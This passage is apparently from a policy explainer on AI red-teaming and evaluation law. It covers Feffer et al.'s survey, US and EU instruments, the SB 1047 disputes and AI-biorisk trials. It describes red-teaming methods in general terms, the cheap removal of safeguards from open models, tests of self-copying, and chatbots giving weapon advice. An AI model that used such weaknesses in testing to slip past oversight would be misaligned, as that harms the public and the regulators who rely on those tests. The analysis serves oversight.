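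Computer security specialists still red-team with an opponent in mind. They model an attacker and map the weaknesses the attacker could use, whereas penetration testers actively try to break into a system. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier writers who insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit". Those writers feared that treating it as one would make people share less information about weaknesses, presumably because few people volunteer their mistakes to an auditor.

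AI companies then applied the term to attempts to make a model produce bad output, mostly by typing prompts. Anthropic published 38,961 attacks that paid crowdworkers produced in one exercise. DeepMind used a language model to attack its own model, Gopher. OpenAI had experts test GPT-4 for at least six months before releasing it. In many such exercises, testers looked for "harmful" behaviour in general and no longer specified which opponent would want it or what that opponent could do.

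In August 2023, the organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, let members of the public attack chatbots from several companies. Each participant could complete only one short task. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams with so little time concentrated on easy attacks, so they may have left harder ones untested. A crowd like this can find weaknesses that a company's staff overlooked, but its results are a poor guide to what a criminal could do with months to spare.

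| Use of the term | Who tests | What they test | Against what threat | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | People playing the enemy | Their own side's plans | A particular enemy | Commanders revise the plans |
| Computer security | In-house or hired specialists | An organisation's systems | A plausible attacker | The organisation fixes the gaps |
| AI companies | Staff, experts, crowdworkers or other models | A model | Often "harmful" output in general | The company decides what to fix and publish |
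| DEF CON, 2023 | Conference participants | Several companies' chatbots | Whatever people can provoke in one task | The specific attacks stay unpublished, at least at first |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Usually a dedicated team | An AI system | Flaws of almost any kind | The company reports to the government |
| EU AI Act ("adversarial testing") | The model's provider | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Systemic risks | The provider documents the test and reduces the risks |

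### What six exercises and 104 papers covered

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether red-teaming was defined clearly enough to base regulation on. They compared six red-teaming exercises (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude, and the chatbots at DEF CON) and surveyed 104 research papers.

The exercises differed in almost everything a regulator would ask about. Some teams tested once, and others used early results to decide where to look next. Members of the public could test the models only through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces, but some experts got versions without safeguards. Specific examples of what had gone wrong were published in only half the cases, and nobody published the full cost.

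All six teams found problematic behaviour, but none of the findings led a company to withhold its model. The companies may have fixed the problems, but they often gave no details of the fixes, so outsiders can't tell. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval that lets a company say it did the exercise without explaining what it found or changed.

The papers varied just as much. In 20 of them, people attacked models by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used programs that altered a prompt step by step until the model failed, and 28 attacked a particular weak point, such as the training process or the model's poor performance in less common languages. The phrase "we red-teamed the model" could describe any of these methods.

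About two-thirds of the papers (69) dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, which they consider unacceptable in any context. They conclude that researchers put too much effort into the first kind. They admit the division is rough. For example, they treat insecure code as something a model should never write, although a teacher of computer security might want some for an exercise.

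When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments, even companies with red-teaming experience wanted a clearer definition and requested concrete guidance.

The paper is easy to misquote because its subtitle is "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Feffer and colleagues say it is security theater to treat red-teaming as an answer to every safety worry. They don't dismiss the exercises themselves, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The cases came from public reports, and companies may do more careful work in private.

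They propose settling a list of questions before, during and after a test. Which version of the model is the team testing, and with which safeguards? Do the testers have the time and computing power a real attacker would have? Who will see the report, and who has to fix the problems? Drafters who answered these questions in the text of a law would replace a vague term with an enforceable duty.

### A definition that came before the standards

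Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this work, which describes the usual practice but doesn't require it. A company could therefore meet this definition without considering an adversary.

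President Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The companies had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from NIST, but NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. Until the guidance was ready, they had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, or the model's ability to copy itself.

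A defender of the order could say that the loose term was useful because it let the government start collecting results six months before the guidance was due, and because a precise definition written in October 2023 might soon have tied companies to outdated methods. The interim duty was also more specific than the definition, since it named the subjects that officials cared about. But it covered only testing that a company "has conducted", so a company that tested less had less to report. A loose term is good enough for finding out what companies already do but a bad basis for deciding whether they have done enough.

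President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*), less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the testing itself. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing. The term "adversarial testing" avoids the military metaphor of "red-teaming", but providers still have to decide which adversary to imagine. A separate code of practice gives the details, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* links the code's testing duties to Article 55.

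### From a count of trials to a legal finding

An evaluation usually produces a count, such as "the model did this in 3 of 50 trials", but a legal duty usually needs a yes or no. Somebody has to decide how many successes are too many. That depends on how much harm one success could do, which the test doesn't measure. Anyone drafting a testing duty, such as the one in California's failed SB 1047, has to deal with this problem.

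Suppose evaluators ask a model 50 times to break into a small practice network. Their notes might read, "This version, with its safeguards on and two hours per attempt, succeeded in 0 of 50 trials." In its report, the company shortens this to "We found no evidence that the model can break into networks." A compliance officer ticks a box marked "tested for cyber risk". An auditor confirms that the company ran the test it had promised. A minister then tells Parliament that the model has passed an independent safety audit. Nobody in this chain has lied, but the 50 trials provide almost no support for the minister's claim.

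Even the company's modest sentence promises more than it seems to. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would fail 50 times in a row in about one test out of 20. By the usual 95% standard, zero successes in 50 trials therefore can't rule out a success rate as high as 5.8%. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts could expect about six break-ins. More trials lower this upper limit but never bring it to zero. It is 13.9% with 20 trials, 3.0% with 100, and 1.0% with 300. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.

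This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what an attacker would do, which is often the weaker assumption. Researchers call getting a model to perform at its best *elicitation*. If the model refused all 50 requests because of its safeguards, the zero measures the safeguards rather than the model's skill. If the testers used a clumsy prompt or withheld software that a criminal would have, 1,000 more trials would only measure that flawed set-up more precisely. The same model might succeed 20 times out of 50 with a better approach.

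The 2023 order's definition of covered models allowed for capabilities that a test might miss. It included any large, general-purpose model that "could be easily modified" to show a dangerous capability, even if the developer had added safeguards.

A law can require a stated amount of effort to find a capability, rather than proof that the capability is absent, along with a record of the number of trials, the tools, the time and the state of the safeguards. The finding would then be "not found with this much effort", which an official can compare with the effort an attacker might make.

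### What the current instruments require

Seven recent laws, orders and promises use the language of evaluation or auditing, but they put quite different duties on companies. The last column of the table gives the strongest conclusion that full compliance would justify.

| Instrument | Force | What it asks for | What compliance would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Signatories evaluate their models and, with two exemptions, have outsiders do so too | Somebody tested the model for systemic risks |
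| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers publish a safety framework and update it | The company has explained how it handles catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration-style disclosures | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, in effect from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As above, plus a yearly independent audit | The company follows the law and has controls to make sure it does |
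| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Binds agencies only | Agencies build a classified cyber test, and companies may offer early access | The government has judged the model's cyber capabilities |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | The company's controls work as intended |
| Pledges of embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Voluntary | Companies let outside evaluators work inside them | Depends on what the evaluators may see and publish |

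The EU code is the only one of these written instruments that asks for outside tests of the model itself and describes how to do them. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) defines model evaluations as "a range of methods used in assessing systemic risks of models", which is as loose as the American definition of red-teaming. But signatories often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Repeated trials in which the model fails a task can't do that, so a company would need another argument, such as that the model is far too weak to attempt the task.

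*European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final code makes external evaluations mandatory, although dropping them was discussed during drafting. The requirement applies only to companies that choose to sign the code. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories can also avoid it by showing either that they were unable to appoint a qualified evaluator or that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code.

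The second exemption depends partly on whether the two models score about equally well on standard tests, called benchmarks. Similar scores are a risky basis for calling a model "safe", because the warm-sounding chatbots kept their benchmark scores while giving worse medical advice.

#### Audits of companies and audits of models

California and New York require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but neither state has a clear way of checking whether developers follow them, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois legislators tried to fix this with a bill that the House supported 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

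The Illinois audits apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If the developer's published framework promises 50 break-in attempts with the safeguards on, the auditor can confirm that the staff made them. But a compliance audit may never address whether 50 attempts were enough, or whether someone should have tested with the safeguards off.

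Checking compliance is still worthwhile, because a company in a hurry might skip a test it had promised. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act also contains detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. But readers can easily mistake these compliance audits for tests of the models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* opens by referring to "audits of frontier AI models", although it later states correctly that developers undergo the audits. An aide who read only the opening could tell a legislator that inspectors will be testing the models.

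The Act also has a weaker provision on outside testing. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report covering its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent of any involvement by third-party evaluators", in Skadden's summary. A developer that involved no outsiders can apparently say so and still release the model.

#### A classified test

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives model evaluation another meaning. Agencies must develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are above the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.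 The order rules out reading any of this as a licensing or approval requirement.

PPC Land reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which shrank after industry objected. It calls the underlying logic of the new order "structurally identical" to that of Biden's, because both are meant to let the government see powerful models before the public does. The orders share that aim, but the duties are very different. Biden's order required companies to report their own results on several kinds of risk. Under Trump's, the government runs its own tests, only on cyber capabilities and only if the company agrees to give access.

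Keeping the test secret makes sense because publishing it could teach attackers what works, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging what the label "covered" is based on. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocates of AI regulation, asked the President to publish at least the voluntary framework. This would show how companies and agencies are supposed to deal with each other, but wouldn't reveal the test.

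#### "Operating as intended"

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, which brings "alignment", a research term too vague for a statute, into a political agreement. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they also promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

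A company could satisfy the Accord by hiring either an auditor or an evaluator. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an evaluator tests what a model does. There is no common auditor or single test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies have agreed to meet and develop standards. "As intended" presumably means as the company intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

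Within a day, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, claimed more than the Accord's text did, writing that it should make people more confident that the technology itself "will work as intended". The outside assessor would look at the controls around a model. Working controls don't guarantee that the model behaves well, and may only help the company notice sooner when it misbehaves.

#### Evaluators inside the company

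Some companies have promised to accept closer scrutiny than any of the American instruments requires. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. No statute requires either company to keep these public promises.

An embedded evaluator sees the tests as they happen and could learn things that a reader of the published report can't, such as how hard the staff tried to elicit a capability, which results they left out, and whether the 50 trials reported were the first 50 they ran. The evaluator could also suggest a better prompt and ask for another run.

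It is less certain whether that would change a company's decisions. Feffer and colleagues observed that conflicts of interest may keep an internal red team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team might recommend it but often can't enforce it. They thought mixing insiders and outsiders could help if the company also had to disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded. An embedded evaluator who can see everything but can't publish a disagreement would give the company good advice but policymakers no new evidence.

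## The disputed technical claims about California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill meant to keep the most expensive AI models from causing a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. During those months, supporters and opponents argued over what it required, often while talking about different versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve, so a claim that was accurate in May could be false by September.

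### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in its final version of 3 September, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. As of June, the most advanced models had used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

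The bill required the developer of a covered model to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests, all before training began. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that just reached the $100 million threshold,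 the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

The table compares this version with the text as introduced (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024), the Legislature's amended text of 5 June, and the changes the Assembly committee proposed on 18 June.

| | 7 February | 5 June | 18 June (proposal) | 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
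| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, plus fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
| Safety standard | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable care" |
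| Copies to shut down | Those held by any "person" | Those held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only those the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuned copy stops being the first developer's responsibility | Never | Above 25% of the original computing power | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
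| Perjury clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The "kill switch" and open weights

Critics called the shutdown duty a "kill switch" and argued that it would end the release of open-weight models, because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, made this argument in a Fortune op-ed in August 2024. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that she also expected other developers to avoid building on a model that somebody might shut down.

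The objection applied well to the February text, which defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy "within custody, control, or possession of a person", where "person" included any individual or company. The committee's June proposal limited the duty for derivative models to those "controlled by a developer", and the committee told the open-source community it could "rest easy". But the proposal's definition of a full shutdown also listed "A covered model" without that limit. Defenders of the bill could reply that an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was exempt, but a company's lawyers might not have wanted to rely on that reading. In the final version, legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the item on covered models too.

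Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, lists four false claims that opponents spread. One is the shutdown claim, which Brookings considers "more ambiguous" than the others. That is fair to Li, who wrote before the final wording existed. But Brookings is wrong that earlier versions "unambiguously" required developer control, because the February text covered copies held by anyone. Li's claim was a reasonable reading of a badly drafted text, and it became false only when legislators corrected the draft.

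### Who answers for a modified model

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model with little computing power. The Answer.AI primer *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose developers had trained it to answer that Taiwan is part of China. After other people fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, it described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed. Under the rule of 5 June, Qwen's developer would have stayed responsible for such changes unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computing power, or about 800 times as much.

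The Assembly committee made the same point a day later with different numbers. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI states that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original amount. The committee asked whether a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others were free to fine-tune so heavily, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." It still kept a high threshold, but proposed letting regulators change it from 2027.

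Supporters of the bill accepted that modifying a model is cheap. Brookings notes that determined people can remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The two sides disagreed about who should be responsible for the result. Howard thinks it should be whoever puts the modified model to use. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm, which is a reason to make the developer check before publishing the weights. Measurement can't settle who should bear a risk that nobody can fully control, but the committee's figures do show that counting operations is a poor way to tell how much a model has changed.

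The final text may have accidentally relieved developers of responsibility for cheap modifications. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that excluded the modified Qwen and nearly every other fine-tuned model. The drafters probably meant *less* than $10 million, since responsibility was supposed to pass to whoever did the fine-tuning once the cost reached that amount. Developers would still have had to explain how their tests addressed later modifications.

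### Base models, release and deployment

Howard's wider argument depends on distinguishing between releasing a model (its weights and code) and deploying a system (running software that uses the model, such as ChatGPT). The weights are a list of numbers that do nothing until somebody runs them. He therefore recommends regulating only deployed systems, because people can test them in the setting where they will be used and can build in human oversight and automatic monitoring.

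He also found a gap in the definitions. The June text defined an AI model as something that infers how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". But a base model, which developers have pre-trained but not yet tuned for chat or other uses, only predicts missing words. Base models account for more than 99% of the computing power used in training, so Howard concluded that the bill would cover almost no large models. He argued that closing the gap would block the open release of all frontier models, because nobody can show that such a flexible tool is safe.

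The drafters had made a mistake. After Howard published the primer, he learned from the committee that the definition was meant for AI systems, not models, and he added a note saying so at the top. The committee's proposal of 18 June applied the definition to "artificial intelligence" in general. Even without the correction, a court might have rejected his reading, because the words a base model predicts can influence a reader or another program, and a training threshold that excluded nearly all training would be odd.

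Howard's claim that a corrected bill would block every open frontier model is too strong. Developers had to consider whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, not whether it was safe for every purpose. They could have published a model too weak to help cause such harm even after others had fine-tuned it. But for a model strong enough to help, he is right that no developer can attach a lasting safeguard to published weights. Wiener had assured developers in an open letter that they could install "reasonable safeguards" if they found a dangerous capability. This would work for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for weights that anyone can download and change.

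The primer explains training clearly, and a legislator's aide could learn a lot from it. But it also argues for a particular decision. Howard writes that he won't judge the bill's aims, but he closes by asking how likely an open superintelligent model would be to save humanity from extinction.

### Whether "reasonable assurance" meant proof

In the February text, a developer could avoid most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected on 5 April that the necessary certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain" (CalChamber, 2024). This was a fair reading of an early draft, because excluding a possibility is a demanding standard, even with the word "reasonably", and the developer had to decide before training, when there was no model to test.

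The Chamber later claimed that this "catch-22" would prevent developers from training frontier models. That was false, because a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model if it met the safety duties. But the Assembly committee agreed with the Chamber about the timing and removed the exemption.

On 5 June legislators changed the standard to "reasonable assurance", which, under the bill, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Opponents still wrote that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible", according to Brookings.

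Engineers and lawyers can easily read "reasonable assurance" differently. An engineer asks which test would show that a capability is absent. No test can, since even 50 failed break-in attempts in a row don't rule out a later success, so the engineer concludes that the law demands the impossible. A lawyer focuses on the word "reasonable" and asks what grounds a careful developer would accept. The bill's explicit definition supports the lawyer's reading, so the claim that the bill required proof was false from 5 June onwards. Engineers still had a practical complaint, because the bill didn't specify how much testing was enough, and a company might have found out only in court.

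In August the legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". Developers would now be judged on how carefully they had worked rather than on how confident they were in the result. Courts know this standard well. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that Californians are already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The final text listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. In Brookings's view, the change probably made the bill less rigorous but easier to predict in court, and the false claim about proof helped bring about the change.

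### Prison for mistakes

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It was referring to a clause, in the bill since February, that required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

The claim was false for every version of the bill that contained that clause. In California, perjury means wilfully stating something one knows to be untrue. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener replied. The 5 June text also protected developers who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, as long as they reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped using the model until they complied.

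Some critics had a better argument, which was that in practice an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company. An officer who has to swear to something as uncertain as a model's capabilities might reasonably worry about that. In the final version, legislators replaced the clause with a required annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Brookings expected little practical difference, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and seldom win them.

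### Whether start-ups were covered

Opponents often claimed that the bill would regulate start-ups and academics. The final text covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one.

The February text had no such limits. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any that could be expected to perform similarly. Computing power gets cheaper and training methods improve, so a small company might have reached that level within a few years. The fear was therefore reasonable until 5 June, when the $100 million floor appeared.

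The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a model, however little the training cost. Brookings treats this as a misreading. But the committee's proposal of 18 June set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models and no minimum cost. If the firm was referring to that wording, its claim was literally correct. It was still misleading, because the threshold was about three times the computing used to train the leading models of the day, which hardly any start-up could have afforded. Adding the $10 million minimum kept the rule from covering inexpensive fine-tuning in later years, when the same amount of computing might be cheap.

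A law can also affect companies it doesn't apply to. Howard argued that if large developers stopped publishing their best models, smaller companies would have to pay commercial providers instead. This prediction about the market may have been right, but it doesn't make the claim that "the bill regulates start-ups" true.

### From the op-ed to the governor

Li's op-ed combined her reading of the shutdown clause with predictions that the bill would "stifle innovation" and hurt academic research. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also opposed the bill. Lofgren argued that it imposed "premature requirements" based on the "underdeveloped science" of AI safety and addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". Her objections do not depend on the mistaken claims about kill switches and prison. Model evaluations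 are immature, although this is also a reason not to rely on developers' own assurances.

Kohler points out that Li was reportedly developing an AI start-up at the time. A young company is unlikely to spend $100 million on training one model, so the bill probably wouldn't have regulated hers soon. Her company might still have benefited if larger companies went on publishing models for others to build on. Readers needed to know about the start-up to judge her predictions. Her claim about the shutdown clause was easier to check, because anyone could compare it with the bill's text.

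Supporters also had interests and made mistakes. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, asked for limits on what the Attorney General could do before any harm occurred, then gave the amended bill measured support. According to Brookings, the amended bill allowed lawsuits only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text limits the main civil penalties in a similar way, but it lists court orders to stop a violation separately, without that condition.

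### The argument in the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, relied on none of the four claims Brookings had criticised. His written reasons are mostly about how a state should decide which models to regulate. He may still have felt the pressure that the four claims helped create. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported.

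He objected that cost and computing power are not the same as risk, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Assembly committee had already conceded that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The final bill let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million floor. A cheap model built to design toxins would therefore have stayed outside the law, however dangerous it was.

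Newsom did not discuss the advantage that a developer can estimate computing power before training, when nobody can test the model. If small models can be dangerous too, that suggests the bill should have covered more models, but the veto left all of them uncovered. Newsom justified the veto by arguing that a law limited to large models could give the public "a false sense of security". This could happen, but he offered no evidence for it.

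Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did apply to a model that people used only to draft letters. The bill's supporters wanted this because the same weights that draft a letter may help somebody attack a power grid, and an attacker won't register the use as high-risk. Rules based on the setting work better for a hiring tool or a medical device. Newsom and Howard both wanted the law to pay more attention to how people use AI, while Wiener wanted it to start with development, and reading the bill doesn't settle that disagreement.

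Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". He did not explain how much evidence would be enough.

### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with Li and other researchers, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose a framework for regulation. Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, thus helped shape what replaced it. The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency, including whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

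Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed a similar approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. It has no shutdown requirement, which ended the argument about kill switches. It also doesn't require developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm from copies that other people have modified, or to provide assurance that a model is safe. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which addresses most of the worries about start-ups.

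These disputes disappeared mainly because the drafters removed the duties that had caused them. A company can publish its safety plan without knowing whether its model is dangerous, so engineers and lawyers have less to disagree about. But a company with a weak plan can also comply by publishing it. The definition of a frontier model still depends partly on computing power, even though Newsom objected to this in 2024.

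Opposition softened but continued. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 as it had opposed SB 1047, while the California Chamber of Commerce was "opposed unless amended", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Californian law still has no specific rule on how far the publisher of an open-weight model should be responsible for what other people turn it into.

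## Explaining uncertain evidence on AI and biological weapons

Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. Policymakers can easily misread the results, because several steps separate a model answering biology questions well from attacks becoming more likely, and most studies test only one of those steps.

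| Step in the argument | How researchers test it |
|---|---|
| A model answers biology questions well | Sets of test questions, or benchmarks |
| People answer questions or write plans better with the model | Trials on computers, in which a comparison group has only the internet |
| People do better in a laboratory with the model | Laboratory trials with the same kind of comparison group |
| Somebody could use the model to make a working weapon | No safe direct test exists, so experts judge from smaller tasks |
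| Attacks become likelier | Forecasters estimate this, taking into account how few people want to attack |

The argument can fail at any step. A model that does well on a virology exam may still confuse a beginner, and a beginner who learns to work in a laboratory will almost certainly never want to hurt anyone. People who want to carry out an attack rarely have the expertise and resources for it, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Most studies focus on novices because AI might supply the expertise that people with a motive lack.

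The evidence for the first step is already strong, but the later steps are much less certain. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by Luca Righetti.

### Experiments without a comparison group

In 2023 several policy papers warned that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons, and cited the same experiment as evidence. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice and colleagues asked three groups of students without scientific training to use chatbots to find out how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave alarming answers. But no students tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show that the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

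An online critic followed up every citation about biological weapons in one of these papers, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Apart from the student experiment, the citations led mainly to company statements based on unpublished data and to an overview that described the risks as largely speculative. The critic argued that evidence for restricting open-weight models should show both that the model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere and that not having it is what stops them from making a weapon.

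The critic also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research and suspected that it had paid for the conclusions it wanted. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded work arguing that AI adds little to the risk.

Some of the same researchers ran a later experiment that also lacked a comparison group. One of them conceded that a group using Google would have made the experiment substantially more rigorous, and that the paper didn't show that current open-weight models significantly increase the risk. But the researcher stood by the paper's main claim, about future models, and argued that they would be useful as cheap expert tutors even if every fact they gave was already public. The critic accepted that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention.

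A forecast about future models can be reasonable, but an experiment that can't detect a difference today adds very little to it. Some people in the field say the best evidence is too dangerous to publish. They may be right, but a legislator who can't see the evidence has to rely on the people who hold it, and should know they are doing so.

Early in 2024, RAND and OpenAI published trials with comparison groups. RAND asked small teams to write plans for a biological attack and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group access to GPT-4. Experts with access scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes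 refused to answer, while OpenAI's participants had a research version with fewer safeguards. Both trials tested models that are long out of date.

The news still reports claims that lack a comparison group. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. One of them, Stanford microbiologist David Relman, found an exchange "chilling" because the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. This is good evidence of the information the model can provide, but a novice, unlike Relman, probably couldn't tell which answers were right.

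The companies replied that the answers reflect public information and don't enable harm in the real world. The second claim doesn't follow from the first either, because someone who would never have found and combined the information may benefit from having it in one place.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (LLM stands for "large language model").

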